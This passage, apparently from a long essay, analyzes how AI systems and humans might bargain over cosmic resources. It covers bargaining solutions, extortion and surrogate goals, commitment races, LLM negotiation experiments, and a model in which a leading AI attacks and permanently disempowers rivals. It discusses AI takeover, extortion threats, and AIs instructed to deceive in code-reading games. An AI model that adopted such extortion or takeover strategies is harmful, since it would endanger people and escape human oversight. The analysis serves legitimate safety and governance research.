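In another of Tomasik's cases, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent, so the disagreement point is 80 and 20, respectively. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get x, the ecologists can get at most 100 − x²/100. Both sides then gain from any deal that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 44.7 and the ecologists as much as the formula allows.

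In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is the deal's value to it minus its disagreement value. Here that gives the welfarists about 33.3 and the ecologists about 88.9. The product is zero if either party gains nothing, and the choice doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure value, because doubling one party's numbers doubles every product. Nash derived the rule from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the economist Ariel Rubinstein later showed that two impatient bargainers who take turns making offers should reach essentially the same deal.

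The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published an alternative in 1975 that gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gains. A party's best possible gain is the most it could gain while the other still gets its disagreement value. The welfarists could gain at most 24.7 and the ecologists 16. Each gets about 55 percent of its maximum, which brings their totals to 33.5 and 88.8.

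The two solutions nearly agree here, but they can differ when a deal that nobody would have chosen is removed. This never changes the result under Nash's rule, but it can under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if it lowers one party's best possible gain. The difference matters most when one party is much easier to satisfy than the other.

### War or settlement for a weak human side

Suppose an AI aligned with humanity faces an unaligned rival. The aligned AI would win a war with probability 0.1 and the rival with probability 0.9. War would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. The rival values resources linearly.

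If human values are also linear, war is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the human side and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the rival. Compared with war, a settlement that gives the human side a share s gains it s − 0.08 and gains the rival 0.28 − s. The product of these gains is largest at s = 0.18, so the Nash solution gives the human side 18 percent. The human side could get at most 28 percent before the rival preferred war, and the rival could get at most 92 percent before the human side did. Each side's best possible gain is therefore 20 points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side a gain of 10 points, so the human side again gets 18 percent. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* states the general rule that both solutions split the surplus equally whenever one party's loss becomes the other's gain at a constant rate.

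Now suppose that 1 percent of all resources fully satisfies the human side, and that smaller amounts satisfy it proportionally. War is worth 0.1 to it, because victory would bring far more than it needs. For shares up to 1 percent, the Nash solution maximizes

(100s − 0.1) × (0.28 − s).

This product is still rising at s = 0.01, where the human side is fully satisfied and gains nothing from a larger share. The Nash solution therefore gives the human side exactly 1 percent. The rival gets 99 percent, compared with the 72 percent it could expect from war.

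The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is slightly less generous to humans. The human side can gain at most 0.9, from 0.1 to 1. The rival can gain at most 0.279, because it could at best push the human side down to 0.1 percent of resources, where humans would do no better than in a war. Each side gets about 97 percent of its maximum gain when humans receive about 0.97 percent of resources, which satisfies 97 percent of their wants.

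If p is the human side's chance of winning and w is the fraction that war destroys, the linear share under both solutions is

p × (1 − w) + w/2.

A side's share falls with its chance of winning a war. With w at 20 percent, cutting that chance from 10 to 5 percent reduces the share from 18 to 14 percent. The formula gives 10 percent even to a side that is certain to lose, because refusing a deal would still deprive the rival of a fifth of everything. That is hard to believe, because a side with no chance of winning would probably also do little damage. The last two rows of the table therefore lower both w and the chance of winning. The satiable columns show how fully the settlement satisfies the human side.

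| Human chance of winning | Resources war destroys | Human share, linear values | Satiable values, Nash | Satiable values, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 100% | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 14% | 100% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 10% | 10% |

Satiable values do well until the human side becomes very weak. In the last row, the rival would lose only about 0.2 percent of all resources by going to war, so it would rather fight than give up the 1 percent that humans want. The formula doesn't address whether humans would have an ally that could fight. It also implies that the weaker side has a reason to make war more destructive, which is one way that bargaining turns into extortion.

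### What can stop a deal

Tomasik cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that, if war is wasteful, two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated split close to their odds of winning. Yet states do go to war, and animals fight too. Two evenly matched bull seals could divide a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injury, but they often fight. Tomasik suggests that it may be easier to find out who is stronger by fighting than by estimating.

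Disagreement about strength can make a deal impossible. Suppose war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side privately estimates its own chance of winning. Each insists on at least 80 percent of that estimate, so a deal is possible only if the two estimates total 125 percent or less. If the rival correctly believes it has a 90 percent chance and the human side thinks its own chance is 30 percent, they can still agree on a human share between 24 and 28 percent. If the human side believes it has a 40 percent chance, no division will satisfy both. When war destroys only 1 percent, the limit falls to about 101 percent, so even slight overconfidence leads to war. Neither side can resolve the disagreement by announcing its strength, because each would get better terms by exaggerating and the other has reason to doubt it.

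The parties can also misrepresent what they want. In the worked example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the human side slightly less than the 1 percent it needs. If that side pretended to need 2 percent, it would receive about 1.9 percent.

Another obstacle is that a party may be unable to guarantee that it will keep a bargain. Suppose the rival is growing so fast that the human side will soon have only a 1 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 1 percent of resources. The human side could accept 18 percent today, but the rival would later want to renegotiate, and the new bargain would give humans only 1.5 percent. War now is worth 8 percent to a human side with linear values, so it would attack immediately unless the rival could commit to the first bargain. A human side with satiable values would be more patient, because even the worse bargain would satisfy at least two thirds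 of its wants, while war now would give it a one-in-ten chance of satisfying them.

Distance makes promises harder to check. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Messages from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to reach the center, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. Inspectors could travel with the decisions, but a galaxy that had broken the agreement could destroy the inspectors. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time for a bargain is before the first probes leave. The alternative is to mix the factions within each galaxy so they can keep one another in check locally.

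Bargaining is also harder with more than two parties, because a subgroup may break away from a deal that every party prefers to fighting alone. Suppose three AIs are equally strong and any two can overpower the other. If they agree to split everything equally, two of them can do better by taking half each. The excluded AI can then offer one of the two 60 percent to change sides. Every possible division is open to a counteroffer of this kind.

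Even fully informed and trustworthy parties may disagree about what is fair. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, score an outcome for each party by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the party likes less. They then choose the outcome that gives the worse-off party the highest score. When two parties with linear values divide resources, this rule gives each of them half, because it ignores who would win a war. A human side that used this standard would demand 50 percent from a rival that expects to get 72 percent by fighting.

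Reasonable people also disagree about simpler cases. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice can sell each token for a cent and Bob can sell each for $10 million. If they can only divide 100 tokens, both bargaining solutions give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens, sells them for a billion dollars, and gives her half. One reader objected that this gives Bob no credit for being able to sell the tokens at a higher price. The reply was that Bob's advantage was luck, and that the money depends equally on both of them agreeing.

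### Refusing unfair offers

A party that accepts any offer better than war will get offers only slightly better than war, but if it accepts only its own idea of a fair deal, it will end up at war with anyone who honestly sees fairness differently. Yudkowsky proposed a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

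In Yudkowsky's example, two agents that know each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If the other agent insists on defecting once while Yudkowsky's agent always cooperates, the other gets 14 and Yudkowsky's agent gets 9. Yudkowsky's agent refuses this deal, because accepting would reward the demand. But it might accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, even if the other sincerely thinks that a fair split would be 11 for Yudkowsky's agent and 13 for itself. The other agent then gains nothing by insisting, because it would have had 12 under the fair deal. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes where it does not feel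 exploited.

A later version of the idea uses chance. The agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better, on average, to offer the fair deal. Suppose the human side in the worked case has linear values and considers 18 percent fair, but the rival offers only 10 percent and demands 90. The human side should accept with a probability q for which

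q × 0.90 + (1 − q) × 0.72 < 0.82,

which means slightly less than five times in nine. The rival then expects just under 82 percent, the same as it would have had from the fair deal, so it has no reason to be greedy. If it demands 90 percent anyway, war follows about 44 percent of the time, and the human side expects 9.1 percent.

Under this policy, the human side must go to war about one time in six over a difference of two points, even if the rival sincerely believes that 84 percent is its fair share. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. The human side would get 16 percent and the rival 82 percent, and 2 percent would go unused. But the rival could then lower its estimate of what humans deserve without reducing its own share, and other readers pointed out that it could use this as a threat. Yudkowsky prefers a rule under which both sides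 get less with each step toward unfairness.

A human side that needs only 1 percent of all resources loses much less by refusing a low offer. If the rival offered it half a percent instead of 1 percent, the rival would gain only half a percentage point but would lose more than 27 points in a war, so a 2 percent chance of refusal is enough to make the smaller offer unprofitable.

The method works only on a rival that considers the refusals when choosing its demand. If the rival has already bound itself to demand 90 percent, the human side loses by refusing. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and two sides that rush into incompatible commitments will fight. The method also requires the human side to know how much the rival would gain from each deal, which the rival may hide.

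### AIs that can read one another's code

AIs might be able to inspect one another's programs, whereas human negotiators cannot read one another's minds. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Roughly, a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code is different, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

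Where it works, this largely solves the problem of promises, since a party can show that its program will keep its side of the deal. It helps only partly with private information. A program may reveal what an AI believes about its strength, but not whether the belief is correct, and a hidden weapon need not appear in the code. The AI might also show one program and run another, or replace itself with a successor that has different goals.

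AIs that can read each other's code still have to decide what is fair. Yudkowsky's two agents, for example, know each other's code but must still choose between 12 points each and a 14–9 split. Readable code may even worsen the race to commit first, because a commitment is more effective when the other side can verify it.

Reading code is also difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament received each other's source code, but analyzing it proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the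 time with revealing names removed from the code, and 84 percent with nearly every label scrambled.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi-K2 write programs that could read each other's code. They told some copies simply to maximize their score, others to maximize it without deception, and others to deceive when that would raise their score. The copies played ten matches against each opponent and could rewrite their programs between matches. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, as the models began to respond to earlier matches. Transparency made cooperation possible, but whether it lasted depended on the game. In a simulation where the more successful types became more common, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins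 on a grid, the pure score-maximizers took over completely.

These games had two players, known payoffs and complete access to short programs. A superintelligent AI's values might be spread across trillions of numbers that even another superintelligence could not easily summarize. But a superintelligence would be far better than o4-mini at reading code, so current models' difficulty with this is poor evidence that inspection would fail.

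### Experiments with language models

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more information helps AI agents reach good bargains. Two copies of the same model negotiated the price of an item as buyer and seller, each instructed to maximize its own gain. The researchers used ten recent models and 15 combinations of the seller's cost and the buyer's value, all of which allowed a mutually profitable price. In one condition, the agents knew only that such a price existed, and in the other, they knew each other's exact cost and value. The researchers scored each negotiation with a version of the Nash product, which is 1 for an equal split of the gains and 0 for no deal.

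In negotiations of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.71 without exact information and 0.83 with it. The same information hurt two other models. Grok 4.7 scored only 0.17 with it, against 0.71 without, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.57, against 0.77. An agent that took about 96 percent of the gains every time would score 0.17, though failed negotiations also lower the average. Knowing the other side's limits seems to have helped some agents find a balanced price and others push for most of the gains. In simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full information cut the realized gains for Claude Opus 5.5 from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum, because buyers and sellers asked for prices that prevented profitable trades.

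At least for current models, this complicates the claim that deals fail because of private information. But the agents could not attack one another, and they lost only an imaginary profit if they failed to agree. Their goals also came from a prompt, while a superintelligent AI might have goals of its own that it cared about far more.

Language models usually reach agreement in commercial negotiations, though the agreements may be poor. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that at most 8.2 percent of negotiations ran out of time, but that the best model scored only 42.3 on an overall measure of deal quality, far below the maximum. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) report that agents correctly work out what the other side wants but fail to use this knowledge, so the opening offers largely determine the result. Superintelligent parties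 would presumably reach better deals, though they might also be less willing to accept poor ones.

Unequal negotiating ability could also decide the terms. In late 2025, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace for employees, and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on employees' behalf. When the researchers reran the trading dozens of times, the choice of model affected outcomes more than the instructions did. If the same holds for stronger systems, humans represented by a slightly weaker AI may get worse terms than the bargaining solutions suggest, because those solutions assume that both sides negotiate equally well.

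Models were much less accommodating in a simulated war. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The actions matched the announcements about 70 percent of the time. Eight of the actions were concessions, some of them minor, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing.

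Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scenarios may also have discouraged concessions, since they cast the models as leaders in disputes over territory, alliances and the survival of their governments. Later models from the same three developers rarely failed to reach a deal in the commercial negotiations of *From Chats to Markets*, so language models' willingness to settle probably depends heavily on the situation. Neither result is a reliable guide to what a superintelligent AI would do in a real dispute over the resources of whole galaxies.

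## Threats, conflict and competition as costs of a divided world

Trade and bargaining can raise the value of a share, but holders who can help one another can usually harm one another too. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't care about it. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or she carries out the threat, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been in it, whereas a trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met.

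### Why holders would threaten one another

Alice has nothing against animals, but she can use their suffering to threaten Bob because it is easy for her to cause and terrible for him. The same can happen between any two value systems that care about different things. Two copies of an AI whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible cannot extort each other this way, because whatever one threatened to do would also be terrible by its own values.

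Suppose the cruelty would cost Alice 1 unit of resources and she demands 10 units. If Bob pays with probability q, her average gain is

10q − (1 − q),

which is positive whenever q is above one in eleven. Extortion can therefore pay even if nine out of ten targets refuse, and in that case most threats end in harm.

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the unit to carry out her threat, so he might reasonably expect her to back down. Her threat is believable only if she has a reputation to protect or can bind herself in advance. Unbreakable contracts would make moral trade easier, but they might also make her threats more credible.

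Adding holders also adds possible pairs of extortionist and target, from 90 with ten holders to 9,900 with a hundred. Suppose each pair has a one in a thousand chance of ending in an executed threat, meaning harm done because a party refused a demand, and that each executed threat uses up a tenth of the extortionist's resources. On average, ten equal holders would then spend 0.09 percent of all resources on harm, a hundred would spend about 1 percent, and a thousand about 10 percent. A fixed chance per pair is pessimistic, since a large group might band together against extortionists, but the example shows why adding holders could do more harm than good.

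### How little harm it takes

A galaxy of paperclips is worth nothing to Bob, but a galaxy of cruelty is much worse than nothing, because Alice chose its contents for how much he would hate them. Forethought gives several reasons why bad things might weigh more than good ones. Some moral views give suffering extra weight, others limit how good the world can be but not how bad, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them.

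If a unit of resources spent on harm does k times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, and a fraction x of all resources goes into executed threats, total value is

(1 − x) − kx.

This assumes that everybody spends the remaining resources as well as possible.

| Harm per unit, compared with good | Value if 2% goes into harm | Value if 5% goes into harm | Share of harm that brings value to zero |
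|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 20 times | 0.58 | −0.05 | 4.8% |
| 100 times | −1.02 | −4.05 | 1.0% |

If a unit of resources used for harm does 20 times as much bad as a unit used well does good, using 2 percent of resources for harm removes more than two fifths of the future's value, and using 5 percent makes the future slightly worse than an empty universe.

A small holder is much more exposed to such harm. If Bob controls a tenth of all resources and the other holders produce nothing he values, his total is 0.1 × (1 − x) − 20x. That total reaches zero when about half a percent of all resources goes into harming what he cares about.

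Extortion can also ruin a value system even if no threat is carried out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources by giving in to those who make them.

### Which moral views lose most

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if carrying out threats used up a small but meaningful part of all resources, the chance of a nearly ideal future would depend on which moral view is correct.

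| How the view counts goods and bads | Prospects for a nearly ideal future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the total of goods minus bads; bads not much weightier | Likely |
| Ceiling on the total; bads much weightier | Unlikely |
| Separate limits on goods and bads, equally far from zero | Unlikely; the total is at most about zero |
| Limit on goods, but none or a far larger one on bads | Unlikely; the total is probably negative |
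| No ceiling; bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is resource-compatible with others |
| No ceiling; bads much weightier | Unlikely |

The verdict in the second row seems too pessimistic for a view with a low ceiling. Suppose 1 percent of all resources, spent well, is enough to reach that ceiling. If 2 percent of resources go into harm, and harm is 20 times as potent as good, the net total is 0.58, which is 58 times what the view needs. The verdict is right if harm is 100 times as potent, or if the view's holder can count only on the goods in its own small region.

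Views with separate limits for goods and bads, on which extra goods cannot offset bads, are a more serious problem. Many people seem to think this way about extreme cruelty, and would not accept that a happy planet elsewhere makes up for a torture chamber.

If people could prevent threats altogether, trade would give every view except the linear ones a nearly ideal future. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. They say they have not studied the problem closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

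### Giving extortionists a harmless target

Baumann suggests in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an agent can make threats harmless, without preventing them, by adopting a surrogate goal. This is an extra and otherwise meaningless goal for others to threaten in place of what the agent really cares about. In Baumann's example, a person who fears being killed comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill them. The person might still give in, but if they refuse, the extortionist makes the sphere and nobody is killed.

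In the 20-to-1 example, if the 2 percent went into spheres, the value of the future would be 0.98 instead of 0.58. Extortionists would still collect as much as before. Baumann thinks they should, because a new goal that made threats more profitable would lead to more of them, while extortionists might punish the agent for adopting a goal that made threats less profitable, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal.

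This balance is hard to achieve. The cost of making a sphere changes with the supply of platinum, while the cost of killing someone does not. An extortionist who wants to raise the stakes might threaten both the sphere and the person, so Baumann suggests a surrogate goal under which larger spheres are worse. An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, so that no one threatens it, and others may doubt that the change is real. Surrogate goals are harder still to use when a threat has several targets. A death threat frightens a whole family, but if each relative has chosen a different surrogate goal, a threat to make one sphere frightens only one of them, and the extortionist may go back to threatening murder. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

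In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. For example, a competitor might threaten to spend $100 on hostile advertising, or to burn $100, unless the user's business leaves the local market. They wanted the model to give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

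Instructing the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats worked much less well than splitting the task into three prompts. With the three prompts, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without knowing that the real threat was harmless. Further training on examples worked about as well but had more side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the trained models changed their behavior by about 9 percent on average, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the three-prompt method.

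The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so current ones may follow a plain instruction better. The experiment also left out the hardest part, convincing an extortionist. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could answer hostile advertising with its own advertising. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Making conflict cheaper

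A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer call one safe if it is certain to do so, so the parties don't have to estimate how the conflict would otherwise have gone.

In one example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to demand the land or give way. Normally a country that makes a demand sends its army, and if both do, a devastating war follows. The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to send only the country's leader and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same apparent stakes, so they should make demands exactly as often as before. If both demand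 the desert, the two leaders confront each other and nobody dies.

Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an army would easily defeat a lone leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each commission can see the other's instructions and must follow the instructions it was given. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study agreements that require less transparency and rely on promises that others can check afterward, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon.

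The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes another version in which two AIs would bargain as usual but, if they failed to agree, would simulate a war and abide by the result. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, and neither has to lower its demands.

An AI might still refuse an agreement to make failed bargaining less destructive, such as by simulating a war instead of fighting it, because it may suspect that the others would then demand more. For example, an AI that would demand 50 percent of a disputed resource if failure meant a real war might demand 60 percent if it expects a simulated one. If its rival then declines to simulate, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. The parties might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. According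 to the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that under certain assumptions each party would want to join, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. One assumption is that each party can verify exactly how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

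Careless rules could also make these agreements impossible. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

Shared enforcement would be more direct: all holders would agree to punish anyone who makes or carries out a threat. Forethought doubts that every party would accept such a system or that it would be stable. A holder whose own values are hard to threaten gains from extortion and has little reason to support a ban on it. The enforcers would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, which Baumann considers quite difficult. A treaty strong enough to end all such rivalry would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

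### Races to commit first

The timing of these remedies matters because the same ability to make binding commitments also rewards committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

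The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs can each build a successor that is bound to demand 60 percent of some resource. Because it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the demands are incompatible. An AI could instead promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but it might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding even more.

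Small disagreements about fairness could have the same effect. Suppose humans need only 1 percent of all resources and their rival has a 90 percent chance of winning a war. If humans commit to the Nash solution and the rival commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, humans will insist on 1 percent and the rival on about 99.03 percent. These claims exceed the total by 0.03 percentage points, and the resulting war would destroy a fifth of everything.

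Even very intelligent agents might rush to commit themselves before others do. Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable would remove the reason to rush, but only if others knew about it before they made their demands. The pressure to commit is strongest when AIs are young and have thought little about bargaining. All of them would benefit from waiting and learning more, but each might do better by going first. Humans are partly protected from such races because they find it hard to bind themselves permanently, whereas an AI might only have to edit its own code.

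One possible safeguard is a waiting period during which new commitments are public but not yet binding. Both AIs in the 60 percent example could then withdraw in time. But somebody would have to enforce the waiting period, and each AI might hold out until the last moment, hoping the other would withdraw first.

### The cost of keeping up

Holders who never threaten anyone may still spend heavily on growth and defense. Economists often model this kind of rivalry as a contest. Suppose N holders with linear values compete for a pool of resources worth 1, and each gets a fraction of the pool equal to its fraction of total spending on the contest. If a holder spends x and everyone together spends X, the holder ends up with

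x/X − x.

A holder gains by spending more until (X − x)/X² falls to 1. If all N holders spend the same amount, each stops at x = (N − 1)/N². Two holders then use up half of the pool. Ten use up 90 percent of it, which leaves each with 1 percent. For someone with linear values, that is worth a tenth as much as a one-in-ten chance at everything, though it would be just enough for people who are content with 1 percent.

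This result assumes that the whole pool is always open to challenge. If defending a region takes far fewer resources than attacking one, holders can stop putting resources into conflict once their borders are secure, and the waste may be small.

Growth can crowd out other goals even if nobody attacks. Two holders might start with equal resources and be able to double them in each of 50 rounds. If one reinvests everything and the other first spends a tenth of its resources on good lives in every round, the second ends up with only about 0.5 percent of the combined resources. If it spent 1 percent in each round, it would end up with about 38 percent.

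One reply is that the generous holder should wait. If it reinvests everything for 50 rounds and only then starts creating good lives, it keeps its half. A patient agent can behave exactly like a ruthless one while competition lasts, then use its gains to pursue its real values. On this view, competition favors patience rather than any particular goal, so a paperclip-maker has no lasting advantage over an AI that wants happy people.

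This is a strong reply, but it holds only if the competition eventually ends. If holders can always lose their territory, the right time to start spending may never come. The patient agent must also keep its values intact through every copy and redesign of itself.

### How selection changes values

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a wave of interstellar settlement in which each colony launches "seeds" that grow into new colonies around more distant stars. Without enforceable property rights in unsettled systems, only settlers whose strategies achieve the highest sustainable average speed tend to stay near the front. Selection for speed then determines how the frontier behaves, whatever most of the settlers originally wanted.

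In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. If our descendants also coordinate only locally, selection will favor those who use up resources fastest.

Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, raises the broader worry that evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Minds that devote no time or resources to play, friendship or art might outcompete minds that do. If consciousness makes minds less efficient, unconscious minds might also outcompete conscious ones, which could leave a highly productive civilization with no one able to enjoy anything.

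Selection needs many generations to work. In *Space races*, a later paper on rapid settlement, probes travel long distances using limited resources, so only a few generations separate the first launch from the last. Competition has fewer chances to shape the settlers' behavior than in Hanson's model, where settlers make short jumps over many generations. *Space races* acknowledges that competitive pressure within a civilization could still lead to different strategies.

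Values can also drift without selection. AIs that keep learning from experience and from one another may change their opinions, and if the changes are random, almost all of them will move the AIs away from what humans care about. If each new generation has a 0.1 percent chance of losing a particular value, that value has a 99 percent chance of surviving ten generations but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand.

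Error-correcting code can keep a goal fixed, but fixing goals may be a handicap in a competitive world, because checking that a successor shares one's values takes time. An AI that does not care what its successors want, as long as they are powerful, can redesign itself faster and copy itself more freely. If that advantage is large, patient agents with good values lose ground even though they spend nothing on those values. I think this is the best answer to the argument from patience, but nobody knows how hard the checking will be for superintelligent AIs. If it is easy, careful and careless agents will grow at nearly the same rate.

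Competition does not always lead to uniformity or make values worse. Plankton have competed in the open ocean for hundreds of millions of years and remain very diverse, partly because any species that becomes common is a good target for others that specialize in exploiting it. Human kindness and loyalty probably evolved in part because groups whose members helped one another did better than other groups. AIs of similar strength may therefore have reasons to be trustworthy toward one another. Those reasons would weaken if AIs could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and they would give little protection to anyone too weak to be a useful partner.

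### What a singleton gains by having no rivals

Unless it meets an alien civilization, a singleton has no rivals that could extort it or expand faster than it does, so it can leave distant stars untouched for a million years while it decides how to use them. It needs weapons only to prevent internal challenges, and it can hold its probes to one purpose instead of letting the fastest ones determine the future. Bostrom (2004) concludes that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy for harmful evolution is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits bring success.

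Most of the resources a singleton saves by not having to defend itself go to whatever it values. If it values computing pi, it only computes more digits. But others who don't care about pi still benefit from the absence of threats, because an AI without rivals has no reason to create things just because somebody else hates them.

The amount of loss that would cancel the advantage of division depends on the kind of loss. Suppose ten holders each have a tenth of all resources, and the alternative for each is a one-in-ten chance of controlling a singleton. Harm is again 20 times as potent as good, and satiable values need 1 percent of resources after subtracting bads from goods.

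| Holder's values | Loss through waste that cancels the advantage | Resources spent on harm that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no trade | Any | Any |
| Linear, share raised to 91% by trade with satiable neighbors | 89% | 3.9% |
| Satiable, keeps its whole tenth | 99% | 0.49% |

In the contest model, ten rivals use up 90 percent of resources. Satiable values would still be better off with a share, but the loss would slightly more than cancel a linear holder's gains from trade. Satiable values are more vulnerable than linear ones to deliberate harm, because they have fewer goods to offset it. If a satiable holder sold its spare 9 percent, harm amounting to only 0.045 percent of all resources would cancel its advantage. If it kept its whole tenth, the threshold would be half a percent. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would turn harm into waste, and executed threats would then have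 to use up 99 percent of all resources before a satiable holder with its whole tenth did better to gamble on a singleton.

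## Whether a division would last and whether humans would be part of it

The argument for division assumes that the holders keep their shares and that humans, or AIs acting for them, are among the holders. But one AI might disable the others before they can defend themselves, or the AIs might keep the peace with one another and leave people with nothing.

### When the first AI ends up alone

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than its rival's lag time plus defense time. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not completed a defense, and a completed defense stops every later attack. Each AI first goes through "takeoff," in which it comes into existence, begins to pursue its goals independently and becomes able to plan an attack or a defense. The lag time is how much later the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff takes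 equally long for both AIs, its length makes no difference. Bostrom thought that a takeoff that speeds up toward the end would favor the leader. In the model it gives the leader no advantage, because an attack succeeds against any undefended rival, however capable.

Nobody knows how long these steps would take, but guesses about their order from shortest to longest are enough to calculate a minimum chance that one AI ends up alone. The leader is certain to win if an attack takes less time than the lag or less time than a defense. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, with a defense taking about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six orders of the three durations.

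| Order, longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The probabilities of the four certain cases add up to 0.92. The true probability could be higher, because an attack can take longer than either the lag or the defense and still take less time than the two together. For example, an attack that takes 10 days succeeds if the lag is 7 days and the defense takes 5.

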